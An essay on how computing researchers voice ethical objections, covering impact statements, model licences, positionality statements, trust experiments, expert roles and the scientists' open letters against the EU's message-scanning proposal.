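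Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of these statements closely. Thirty per cent discussed efficiency, 24% bias and 19% privacy, but only 6% mentioned jobs. Some authors denied that their work could have any negative effect. Others praised their work at length and ended with a short caveat. One team, for example, wrote that any method of its kind might have military uses and "our work is no exception". This remark is honest, but it would fit hundreds of other papers, so an official planning a military use learns nothing from it about this one.

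The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It warned of phishing, disinformation and fraudulent student essays, and people later used language models for all three. OpenAI restrained the use of GPT-3 itself for a while by keeping the model on its own computers and deciding who could have access.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. The main venues' rules now differ a good deal. The table covers the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR; ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main language processing conferences; and ACM FAccT (2026), which specialises in fairness and accountability.

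| Venue | Compulsory | Optional or easily met |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist that includes a question on positive and negative impacts | A separate section on impacts |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement | Its content, since in many cases authors may copy a stock sentence |
| ICLR 2027 | A section on the authors' use of AI | An ethics statement of up to a page |
| ACL Rolling Review | A section called "Limitations" and a checklist on responsible research | A separate section on ethics |
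| ACM FAccT 2027 | A statement on the use of generative AI in writing the paper | Statements on ethics and on the authors' standpoint |

In ICML's stock sentence, authors state that their work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that if a reviewer later raises an ethical concern, it will be clear that the author copied the sentence. Two of the five venues are stricter about chatbot help with a paper than about whom the research might hurt.

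The NeurIPS checklist allows "No" as an answer to its question on impacts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives that answer and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "No" is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward candour about harms. For a paper on statistical tests like this one, answering "No" may well be better than inventing a harm.

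Another weakness of checklists is that few people see them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) describes the NeurIPS checklist as long, tedious and unseen by readers. Language conferences have begun to address this by publishing each completed checklist with its paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Some security conferences go further and require an ethics section in every submission, one of the measures that *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) tracks.

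Requiring researchers to write about ethics might still change what they do, even if the writing is dull. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It identified 2,498 ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, it traced 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions. In 217 cases, nothing relevant had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they discussed the problem. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing names from the data or restricting access to it.

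Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One author told the interviewers that review was "really about an editorial process". The study cannot count projects that researchers gave up because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect. It could also overestimate the effect, since some of the 76 might have made the same changes anyway. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

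### Intended uses, limitations and licences

A researcher who wants to prevent a particular use of a model has to name that use. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 that every released model come with a "model card", a short document that lists its intended and out-of-scope uses. A limitations section serves a different purpose. It might include "We did not test this model on people over 65", a performance objection that the next team can remove by running that test. No test can remove an objection in principle, such as "Nobody should use this model to decide who gets a home visit". Putting such an objection in a limitations section invites readers to treat it as a technical problem awaiting a solution.

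A licence can give a statement of intended use legal force. NeurIPS asks authors who release data or models to attach licences that state the intended use. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, did this in 2022 when it released the language model BLOOM. Its licence forbids using the model in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, for instance to predict that someone will commit fraud. Anyone who shares an adapted version must pass on the same restrictions, which is meant to keep them with the model even when people share it without the paper.

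Enforcing a licence still requires somebody to notice a breach and be willing to sue. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had no obvious way to stop it. A licence's owner can also waive its restrictions, as Meta did a few days later when it announced that it would let American defence agencies use Llama.

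A foreign army is the hardest user for a licence to restrain. Most disputes over risk scores, however, involve users such as county welfare departments and police forces in democracies, which have lawyers, publish their contracts and can be sued at home. A licence like BLOOM's would probably deter many of them from using the model it covers, but they can now choose from many others with fewer conditions.

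Withdrawing a resource doesn't always work either. In 2019 Duke University took down a collection of surveillance-style video of its students, and Microsoft removed a database of photographs of about 100,000 people, after critics pointed out that both were being used to develop surveillance technology. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan later examined nearly 1,000 papers that used these two collections or a third. They found that researchers were still using the two withdrawn collections through copies and derived datasets.

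That is about the closest evidence there is for the 2020 claim, and it concerns use by other researchers. No published study appears to have measured whether disclosing values reduces misuse, so for now the claim that disclosure makes work harder to exploit is a reasonable guess. Such a study would need an agreed definition of misuse, a way of finding it and a comparison group. A site that distributes thousands of models could run a version of it by randomly choosing which download pages prominently show the authors' excluded uses, then checking a sample of the products built on each model.

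### Saying who you are

In a positionality statement, authors describe their own standpoint and how it may have shaped their research. These statements are common in the social sciences and have spread to parts of computing. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), which examines how far research at FAccT concentrates on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, includes a typical one. It describes the authors as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, based in the United Kingdom, with backgrounds in fields such as privacy and software engineering. Readers might find this relevant to a paper about Western dominance, but they have to work out for themselves which decisions in the analysis it affected.

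Many more such statements appeared after FAccT's organisers recommended them in 2024. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) analysed every one published at the conference since 2018. They praise some, but found that authors often listed aspects of their identity without saying what difference these made, and that those employed by industry seldom reflected on their employment. They worry that readers will rely on stereotypes to infer what the statements leave out. Barocas, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, makes this criticism as someone who wants researchers to acknowledge their politics.

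Researchers in other parts of computing report similar trouble. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (Singh, Dechant and colleagues) reviewed papers on human-computer interaction and surveyed 75 researchers, and found that people often regard positionality statements as box-ticking. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (de Sousa, 2024) describes a further difficulty in software engineering, where the field prizes objectivity and reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. FAccT preserves anonymity by having authors leave out any identifying statement until the paper is accepted, so reviewers cannot ask how the statement relates to the results.

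*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) points out that revealing an identity may do the most harm to researchers who already face discrimination, and suggests that political beliefs or training may sometimes be more useful to report. This seems right if the aim is to limit misuse. Learning where the researchers behind a crime forecast grew up will not stop a police chief from using it for patrols, but if they wrote "we oppose using this to allocate patrols", critics could at least quote that against the chief.

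### Refusing the work

Parnas left the missile defence panel on his own, but employees of technology companies have acted together to refuse work. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage through Project Maven. Thousands of Google's staff signed a letter of protest. The company let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Ben Green includes Project Maven in a list of controversies in the opening article of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021).

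The programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Refusal did not stop the military from getting its software, but it kept one of the most capable companies out of weapons work, at least officially, for more than six years. Refusal has most effect when few people can do the job, which is less and less true of routine machine learning, particularly since AI systems now write much of the code. People who refuse also lose the chance to argue from inside. Many would refuse anyway because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, and that reason holds even if another contractor does the work.

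### What disclosure does to trust

The Parnas case does not show how much authority scholars lose by stating their values. Several experiments have tested this, mostly with environmental scientists and members of the public.

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, ran two online experiments in which participants read about a scientist discussing bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In different versions, the scientist disclosed no values, a commitment to public health or a commitment to economic growth, and reached different conclusions. Acknowledging values could lower the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether the participant shared those values, whether the conclusion ran against those values, and whether the scientist went on to recommend a policy. Nautilus' *Should Scientists Publish Their Personal Biases*, which reports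 494 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, sums up the result more simply as "Transparency hurts".

Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the work with a larger sample. Participants trusted a scientist who disclosed putting public health first more than one who disclosed putting economic growth first. These results suggest that trust depends heavily on which value the scientist discloses, so openness may reduce trust only when the audience finds the disclosed values suspect.

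In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility, with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a specific policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon emissions from coal plants, and dropped only when he urged the country to build more nuclear power stations. Again, the particular position he took seems to have mattered more than whether he took one.

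Taking sides in party politics is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Floyd Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and showed the endorsement to a random subset of them. Seeing it greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, and the share of them who asked to see the journal's articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' responses hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement altered anyone's view of the candidates. *Nature*'s editors responded that they would still endorse a candidate when the occasion demanded it.

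These experiments measured what ordinary Americans thought of a scientist or a journal after a few minutes' reading. None of them tested officials, who may know the scholar, have advisers and see the same person testify for years. Nobody appears to have repeated them with AI researchers. Researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that opinion of them divides less along party lines. Declaring a value might therefore hurt public opinion of a computing scholar less today, or it might start to divide that opinion by party.

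Kevin Elliott, who led the 2017 experiments, still favours openness. He argues in *Rather Than Being Free of Values, Good Science Is Transparent About Them* that values are part of research whether or not anyone admits it, and that discussing them helps people tell well-supported conclusions from weaker ones. This is a good reason to disclose values even if doing so loses some trust. Parnas's critics accused him of politics anyway, and trust that depends on the audience not knowing something is fragile.

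### How political an expert should be

The debate over whether researchers should disclose their values is partly about the role of experts. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) argues that data scientists should see themselves as political actors, and responds to three reasons they give for not doing so.

Green argues that engineers share responsibility for the effects of what they design, because technology shapes what people can do with it. He rejects the excuse "I'm just an engineer", which assumes that a tool's effects depend on its users. When critics attacked a program that classified crimes as gang-related, one of its senior authors replied, "It's basic research." Green also rejects the claim that "our job isn't to take political stances", because staying out of politics is itself a political stance that helps to preserve existing arrangements. Others say that the perfect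 should not be the enemy of the good, but Green objects that people running "social good" projects rarely define good. A risk score that makes jailing people before trial slightly fairer may also make the practice harder to abolish.

Green's strongest point is that an expert who builds a tool for a police force has already helped one side. But Green defines politics as anything that affects who gets what, which is broad enough to include dentistry. A data scientist could accept this definition and still not know what to support or whether announcing it would help. Green grants that the field will never share one political vision, yet hopes it will serve social justice, which Green understands largely as the removal of oppression. However, a data scientist who favours stricter immigration control and takes Green's advice seriously might build better software for ICE.

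Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in *The New York Times* in 2025 that teachers of technical subjects should keep their politics out of the classroom. His position has considerable merit because students cannot easily leave or argue with the person who grades them, and knowing about algorithms gives a lecturer no special authority on immigration. Zhang's results also suggest how quickly people can lose confidence in an institution that seems to side with their political opponents.

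However, teaching students to minimise a model's errors without discussing which errors are worse implies that the question is unimportant or is for someone else to answer. Connolly notes that the 2023 model curriculum for computer science gives society, ethics and the profession only 6.7% of its recommended core hours, and that even this was nearly double the previous figure. A lecturer can follow Barak's rule and still teach the subject by having students calculate a threshold under several weightings of the errors, without saying which weighting to prefer. The rule also allows the lecturer to sign public letters outside class.

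The political scientist Roger Pielke offered another way to divide experts' work in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An expert can publish research, answer factual questions when officials ask, argue for one policy, or set out a wide range of options and explain what each would do. Pielke calls an expert who does the last of these an honest broker. He accepts open advocates but objects to "stealth" advocates, who claim to be talking only about science while they promote a policy. Some of the purely technical letters against government systems come close to this.

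Amsterdam compared Smart Check only with its existing caseworkers. An honest broker would also have compared it with random checks, a clearer application form and a search for people who were missing out on benefits. A wider choice is useful to politicians of any party, and the expert can offer it without winning an argument about values.

A broker still has to decide which policy options to list. If the list includes an algorithm that searches every claimant's file, people who consider such searches intolerable will feel that they have already lost, and if it doesn't, the officials who wanted the algorithm will say the same. Pielke responds that brokering works best in committees whose members disagree with each other.

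Computing has few committees of that kind. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that the conference borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, avoid votes, attach fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely" and record their disagreements. Bommasani concedes that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and supply many of its attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. A panel might agree fairly quickly on how often risk scores are wrong, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on whether anyone should go to jail because of one. Members with a view on that question would have to publish it under their own names.

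## Taking the objection to policymakers

A computing scholar who knows what to object to still has to reach someone who can change the plan before it is final. Many choose an open letter because it is quick and journalists can quote it. But the people who draft laws may pay closer attention to other forms.

| Form | Who reads it | When it can still change the text | What it costs the author |
|---|---|---|---|
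| Open letter | Journalists, campaigners, politicians' staff | Before governments and parties settle their positions | Minutes to sign, weeks to write, and a public link to one side |
| Consultation response | The officials drafting the rule | Before the final version | Days of unpaid work that few people will see |
| Testimony | Committee members and their staff | While the committee is writing amendments | Preparation, and hostile questions in public |
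| Expert evidence in court | A judge and the other side's experts | After a law or tool exists, and usually for one use of it | Months or years, cross-examination, often secrecy |
| Standing scientific body | The governments or institutions that set it up | Before anyone has proposed a law | Years of meetings, and wording the author can't control |

Computing scholars probably underuse consultation responses. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores one. The agency would therefore have to answer a two-page comment showing that a tool's error rate is 20 times what it assumed, but it could ignore an open letter with the same arithmetic unless somebody also filed the letter as a comment.

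A court can give a scholar access to the system. In a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines, a judge let University of Michigan computer scientist Alex Halderman and a colleague examine one of the machines for 12 weeks. They reported serious flaws in July 2021. The court kept the full report sealed until June 2023, and in March 2025 the judge ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Halderman learned far more about the machine than any letter writer could have, but he had to wait almost two years to publish the details.

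### The letters on message scanning

The scientists' campaign against an EU plan to scan private messages is a good test of open letters as a tactic, because it has run since 2023 and lawmakers have rewritten the plan several times.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control". The proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to look for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. This included end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A service can't search those on its own computers, so software would have to check them on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning.

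More than 300 scientists from 32 countries published a letter against the proposal on 4 July 2023. Two weeks later it had over 450 signatories, according to Troncoso and Preneel's *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns* (2023). The German news site netzpolitik.org published the full text under the headline *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg*.

Much of the letter concerns perceptual hash functions, which turn images into short strings. Similar images should give similar strings, so a service can compare users' pictures with a list of strings from known abuse images without handing out the images themselves. The scientists wrote that for every known function of this kind, someone can alter an abuse image slightly so that it no longer matches. Someone can also make an innocent picture that does match and use it to frame its recipient. A company can make both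 attacks harder by keeping the function secret on its own servers, but not if it installs the function on everybody's phone.

The same group of researchers, with changing signatories, objected to later drafts as well.

| Scientists' letter | The draft they were answering | What lawmakers did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Commission's proposal, covering encrypted messages | In November 2023, Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages and wanted a judge to approve each order |
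| May 2024 | A Belgian plan to scan pictures and videos if users "consented", and otherwise stop them sending any | In June 2024, Belgium withdrew the plan before governments voted |
| Autumn 2024 | An August 2024 draft with some concessions, still requiring client-side scanning | Governments failed to agree |
| September 2025 | A Danish draft that again made scanning compulsory | In November 2025, governments dropped the duty to scan |
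| December 2026 | Permanent permission for companies to scan unencrypted messages without suspicion | Ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators are due to meet on 8 December |

The September 2025 letter made the broadest claim, that accurate detection for hundreds of millions of users was not feasible "independently of the specific filter" (quoted in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*). The autumn 2024 letter addressed a draft written partly in response to earlier criticism. It argued that the plan was still disproportionate and ineffective, according to the summary in CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics*.

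Since November 2025 the argument has mostly been about voluntary scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo were already searching some messages for abuse material under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) collects reactions to the governments' new position, including the complaint that rewards and penalties would make "voluntary" scanning hard to refuse. A later update quotes Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, on Parliament's decision in March 2026, by a single vote, to reject automated assessment of unknown content. The temporary exception then lapsed.

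The exception came back in July. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to get it through (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*), and governments adopted it on or shortly before 23 July. It lets companies scan chats until 3 April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, 2026, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*). The scientists had asked for that exemption more insistently than for anything else.

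The permanent law is not yet settled. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the choice in June as one between letting companies scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. Parliament wants searches limited to particular users and known images, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming in everyone's unencrypted messages, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Talks on 29 September failed. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, reports that the Council presidency explained this by saying it has no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments oppose orders against named users, and others oppose orders that lead to scanning everybody.

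On 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers with a relevant doctorate or equivalent published another letter to the Council, its presidency, Parliament and the national delegations. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports that they support Parliament's position that only suspects identified by a judicial authority should have their messages analysed. Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026) reports that the letter had more than 650 signatories by the next day.

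Breyer (2026) points out in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that the letter came out one day before the ambassadors met. The timing was good for press coverage but left little chance of changing a government's position, since ministries usually send their ambassadors instructions beforehand. The letter had a better chance of influencing the members of Parliament who would negotiate a week later.

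Even the exemption for encrypted messages is less secure than it looked in the summer. All three institutions had provisionally agreed to keep encrypted content out of the permanent law. But a leaked Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection from the part on voluntary scanning, according to the German bar association, cited in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The association fears that companies could then scan on users' devices. Reuter wrote that the ambassadors had met on 2 December but did not report the outcome, and thought it far from certain that the talks would finish on 8 December.

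Statewatch's *Statement to EU countries* notes that in 2023 the UK government said it would not enforce similar clauses in its Online Safety Bill until the technology made that possible. Statewatch thought that would probably never happen. The technical objection delayed enforcement for an unknown period, but the clauses stayed in the law. Once a minister has approved minimum standards of accuracy and a scanner meets them, the regulator, Ofcom, can order companies to use it without a new act of Parliament.

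### Checking the scientists' arithmetic

The 2023 letter's argument about false alarms is mostly right, but it overstates the problem when it says that scanning billions of items a day would produce hundreds of millions of false alarms. If 5 billion items produced 500 million false alarms, the filter would be wrong about one innocent item in ten, and no company would use a filter that bad. The letter's other figure, millions of errors a day on one large app, would require an error rate of only about one in 1,000.

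A calculation per person is more useful to a legislator. Suppose someone sends 1,000 innocent pictures a year, and a filter wrongly flags a share f of such pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − f)^1000.

If f is one in 1,000, the chance is 63%. If f is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%, but among 400 million people that is still 400,000 a year whose private pictures a stranger may look at. In practice, errors cluster on certain people. A parent who sends beach photographs of small children might get flagged repeatedly, while most people never would. So fewer people would face false alarms than the formula suggests, but each would face more of them.

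The scientists were wrong to say that innovation cannot improve matters. No filter will be free of errors, but cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million would help a great deal. Legislators have to decide how many false alarms they would accept for each child the scanning protects. The scientists couldn't settle that in their letter, partly because companies kept their designs secret and nobody had evaluated them openly.

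The scientists also wrote in 2023 that AI systems "lack context and common sense" and were unsuited to recognising grooming. Those claims are now dated, as are the 2017 warnings about software that reads social media posts. The scientists would now have to argue about error rates at scale, which is a better argument.

The scientists who signed the letter were careful in their forecast, saying only that they did not expect anyone to build a reliable way of finding known images on users' devices within 10 to 20 years. Two weeks later, Troncoso and Preneel extended this forecast, writing that detecting new images and grooming would not be feasible "in decades to come". A signatory who had agreed to the first claim might not have agreed to the second. The letter also wrongly says that Apple deployed client-side scanning in 2021 and withdrew it in less than two weeks. Apple announced the system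 in August 2021, postponed it about four weeks later and never launched it. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a critic can use it to suggest that the scientists were careless about the rest.

The letter's argument that has lasted best would hold even if scanning worked. The strings on the list reveal nothing about the pictures they came from, so a government could add strings for images that criticise it without outsiders knowing. Better AI doesn't remove this problem. The letter also said that scanning might be acceptable where there was prior suspicion. That is close to the position Parliament adopted four months later and the one the scientists endorsed in 2026.

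### Replies from officials and child protection groups

Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, answered the 2023 letter within two weeks. Troncoso and Preneel said that she attacked claims they had never made, but their account of her reply is not neutral. Her case was stronger on some points than they acknowledged.

Johansson said that the proposal did not require any particular technology. That was true of the text, but companies would still have needed some technology to comply with it. A company with encrypted messages would have had to drop the encryption or scan messages on users' devices, so the scientists were entitled to judge those two options.

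She also argued that detection was not new, since companies had been matching known images for years. Troncoso and Preneel replied that matching had worked only where services were not end-to-end encrypted. This was a good answer in 2023, but it is much weaker against a law that exempts encrypted messages, so the 2026 letter had to rely more on false alarms and on what happens to people's pictures after they are flagged.

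Johansson's assurance that services would scan only for child abuse material is a promise about how future governments will act. The scientists predicted that the police would soon ask to scan for terrorism and organised crime too. Cryptographers have authority on the claim that outsiders could not detect such a change, but no special authority on the prediction itself, which has some historical support.

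Troncoso and Preneel gave their weakest reply to her point that providers must prevent abuse on their services. They wrote that abuse happens in the real world and that online services "are used only to spread the material". But adults groom and blackmail children through messages, and circulating pictures of abuse harms the children in them again. Their preferred remedies, social services and easier ways for users to report abuse, may well be better value. Troncoso and Preneel would have been more persuasive if they had given a cost and estimated how many children would be helped.

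Child protection groups defend the matching of known images by arguing that it works. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, wrote in November 2025 that the technology was effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The 2026 letter calls it "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". Both sides can be partly right, because matching catches people who share known images without disguising them, of whom there seem to be many, but does much less against people who alter a file.

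The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which also answered the 2023 letter, uses matching in its Project Arachnid to find known images on the open web and ask hosts to remove them. That work is valuable, and the case against scanning private messages doesn't apply to it. Spain's representative made a related argument in the negotiations, saying that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Those finds are a reason to search TikTok, but they are very weak evidence of how much abuse material a scanner would find in private messages.

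Governments also have a practical worry. The Commission's representative said that not every company searches on a large scale across the EU because of legal uncertainty. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports the Internet Watch Foundation's warning that children will be at risk unless negotiators agree "without delay". The July exception weakens this argument, since companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028 whatever happens on 8 December.

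### Age checks, where delay helps the other side

In March 2026, more than 400 researchers signed a letter about online age checks, which make people prove they are old enough to use a site. Its subject and many of its worries were similar, but the researchers were in a much worse position.

Governments can't compel services to scan messages until they agree on a law, so every failed negotiation gives the scientists part of what they want. Age checks, by contrast, were already law in several countries. Britain had required them for pornography sites since July 2025, and Australia had barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social networks since December 2025. Neither country needed another vote for the checks to continue. The two issues are also connected in the EU, where a critic quoted by Tsai warned that the governments' position on child abuse material would bring in age checks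 that end anonymity.

The age verification industry answered, with some justification, that the scientists had judged only the worst designs. A site that asks for a photograph of a passport collects the visitor's name, address and date of birth. In a better design, a bank or government that already knows someone's age gives their phone a signed token. The phone then uses cryptography to prove that its owner is over 18, without revealing anything else or letting the issuer see which site asked. An objection to collecting passports does not apply to that design.

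However, if a law accepts either design, some sites will use each. The British rules let sites choose among several methods, including photo identification and estimates of age from a face. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Many of those users had sent the pictures to contest a decision about their age. Scientists can fairly judge the worst design a law allows, and the industry's reply is an argument for prohibiting that design.

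Better cryptography would also leave some objections unanswered. A teenager can borrow an adult's phone or use a service that makes them appear to be in another country. Adults without the right documents would still have trouble, a danger that EDRi's *Open letter* raised about the EU plan.

### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

Scholars can also address the organisations that advise policymakers. In July 2019, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton published a statement on the risk scores that US courts use before trial. They wrote that technical flaws undermined the accuracy, validity and effectiveness of these tools, and recommended other reforms.

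The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted risk scores for years as an alternative to cash bail, withdrew its support in February 2020, seven months after the researchers' statement. Its main reason was that the tools rely on data reflecting structural racism. The researchers had made that argument, but so had more than 100 civil rights organisations in a 2018 statement, and community groups had been making it for longer. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the researchers persuaded the institute.

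The reversal did not bind any court, and many courts kept using the scores. That November, California voters chose, by about 56% to 44%, to keep cash bail and reject a law that would have replaced it with risk assessment. The bail industry, which would have lost its business under the law, paid for much of the campaign against it, so the result can't be credited to the researchers alone.

### Measuring influence

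It is hard to tell who influenced a law when many groups object at once. By the time the scientists published their first letter on message scanning, technologists had signed CDT's *Open Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023), and nine industry associations had asked for amendments, according to Dot Europe (2023). The Council's own lawyers had given an opinion in April 2023, which CPJ's *Statement to EU countries* (2023) cites. More than 80 organisations backed CPJ's statement, and Stop Scanning Me's *133 civil society groups call on the EU* records a larger coalition asking for the proposal to be withdrawn.

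A researcher could look for a demand that only the scientists made and see whether it entered the law. The 2023 letter contains few such demands, since civil society groups also wanted encryption protected and searches limited to suspects. The lawyers' argument may have mattered more than the scientists'. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, says Parliament is holding firm because a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate scanner. In anoni.net's summary of the German cable, governments argue about legal certainty, grooming and who has already conceded what, but not about error rates.

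The letters may still have had an effect. The scientists' work may have reached the negotiators through lawyers and campaigners, since the EDRi letter explicitly builds on it. Judges assessing whether surveillance is proportionate also need to know how often it would be wrong.

Political scientists have measured influence over many laws at once. In a 2006 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 US federal rules with nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Heike Klüver compared drafts and final texts for 56 European policy issues with the positions of about 2,700 interest groups. Groups had more success when their coalition offered more information, public support and economic weight. Both studies are correlational, and a government may already have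 favored the winning side's position. They still suggest that scholars should care about which coalition they join, even though joining makes their own contribution harder to see.

The best experimental evidence that presenting research to decision-makers can change policy comes from Brazil. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection of mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending made a mayor's town 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap and would bring in money. A computing scholar usually tells officials to give up something they have already promised, and no comparable trial has tested that.

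A scientific society could test whether briefings affect what legislators do. It could pick half of the members of a legislature's relevant committees at random, offer them a briefing on a scanning tool's error rates, and compare their amendments and questions with those of the rest.

### Who can afford to speak

Scholars who object to a company's product may depend on that company for money. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's opinion, but a sponsor may gain just by choosing which questions get studied.

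Financial interests can favor different sides of a policy debate. Technology companies wanted the EU scanning proposal amended, while Thorn, an American charity that sells detection software, lobbied for it, as Balkan Insight reported in 2023. Officials learn something useful when a signatory discloses a grant from Meta or a witness discloses a contract with Thorn.

Access is a bigger obstacle here. In most countries a researcher can't lawfully possess the images needed to test a detector, so outsiders can't check a vendor's claim that its software is 99.9% accurate, and the vendor can't easily prove it to them. A charity or police body that lawfully holds the images could run the test for both. It could accept innocent pictures and attacks from researchers and publish the error rates. The 2023 letter reports that prototypes funded by the British Home Office did poorly in evaluations.

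Since 29 October 2025, EU law has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This right does not cover a welfare agency's fraud-detection model, for which scholars still depend on freedom of information laws, leaks, lawsuits or the agency's goodwill.

People who test systems without permission take legal risks. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias counts as security research. Companies can also still sue. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on the platform, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but only after months of legal costs. In 2024 hundreds of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend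 people who test their models responsibly.

The risk has grown for foreigners in the United States. In December 2025 the government announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship, including Imran Ahmed, the head of that same centre. A judge blocked the underlying policy in July 2026. American citizens have worried too. Scientific American's *Top U.S. Scientists Speak Out against 'Climate of Fear' Wrecking U.S. Research* reports that when about 1,900 scientists warned in 2025 of damage to US research, many researchers feared that speaking out would make them targets.

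A long list of signatories gives some protection, because it is hard to punish 594 people. It protects a professor with a permanent post better than a doctoral student on a visa. So the people who sign are not a random sample of those who agree, and officials should not infer much from who is missing. Experiments on whether audiences trust scientists who take positions do not capture the risk of losing a visa or grant, because the scientists in them were invented.

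### Consensus, and waiting for it

A standing scientific body can protect individuals, and it can start work before a minister has promised anything. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to convene one modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes softens the wording, but makes the summaries hard for them to dismiss later. A NeurIPS panel could write more freely, but governments would have no obligation to read its reports.

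The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together about 100 experts, many of them nominated by governments. It summarises evidence about general-purpose AI and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Neither is designed to test whether a county's child protection score works, or to estimate for the EU how many innocent pictures a given filter would flag. A smaller standing panel that tested particular tools on request would be more useful in most of the disputes that computing scholars join.

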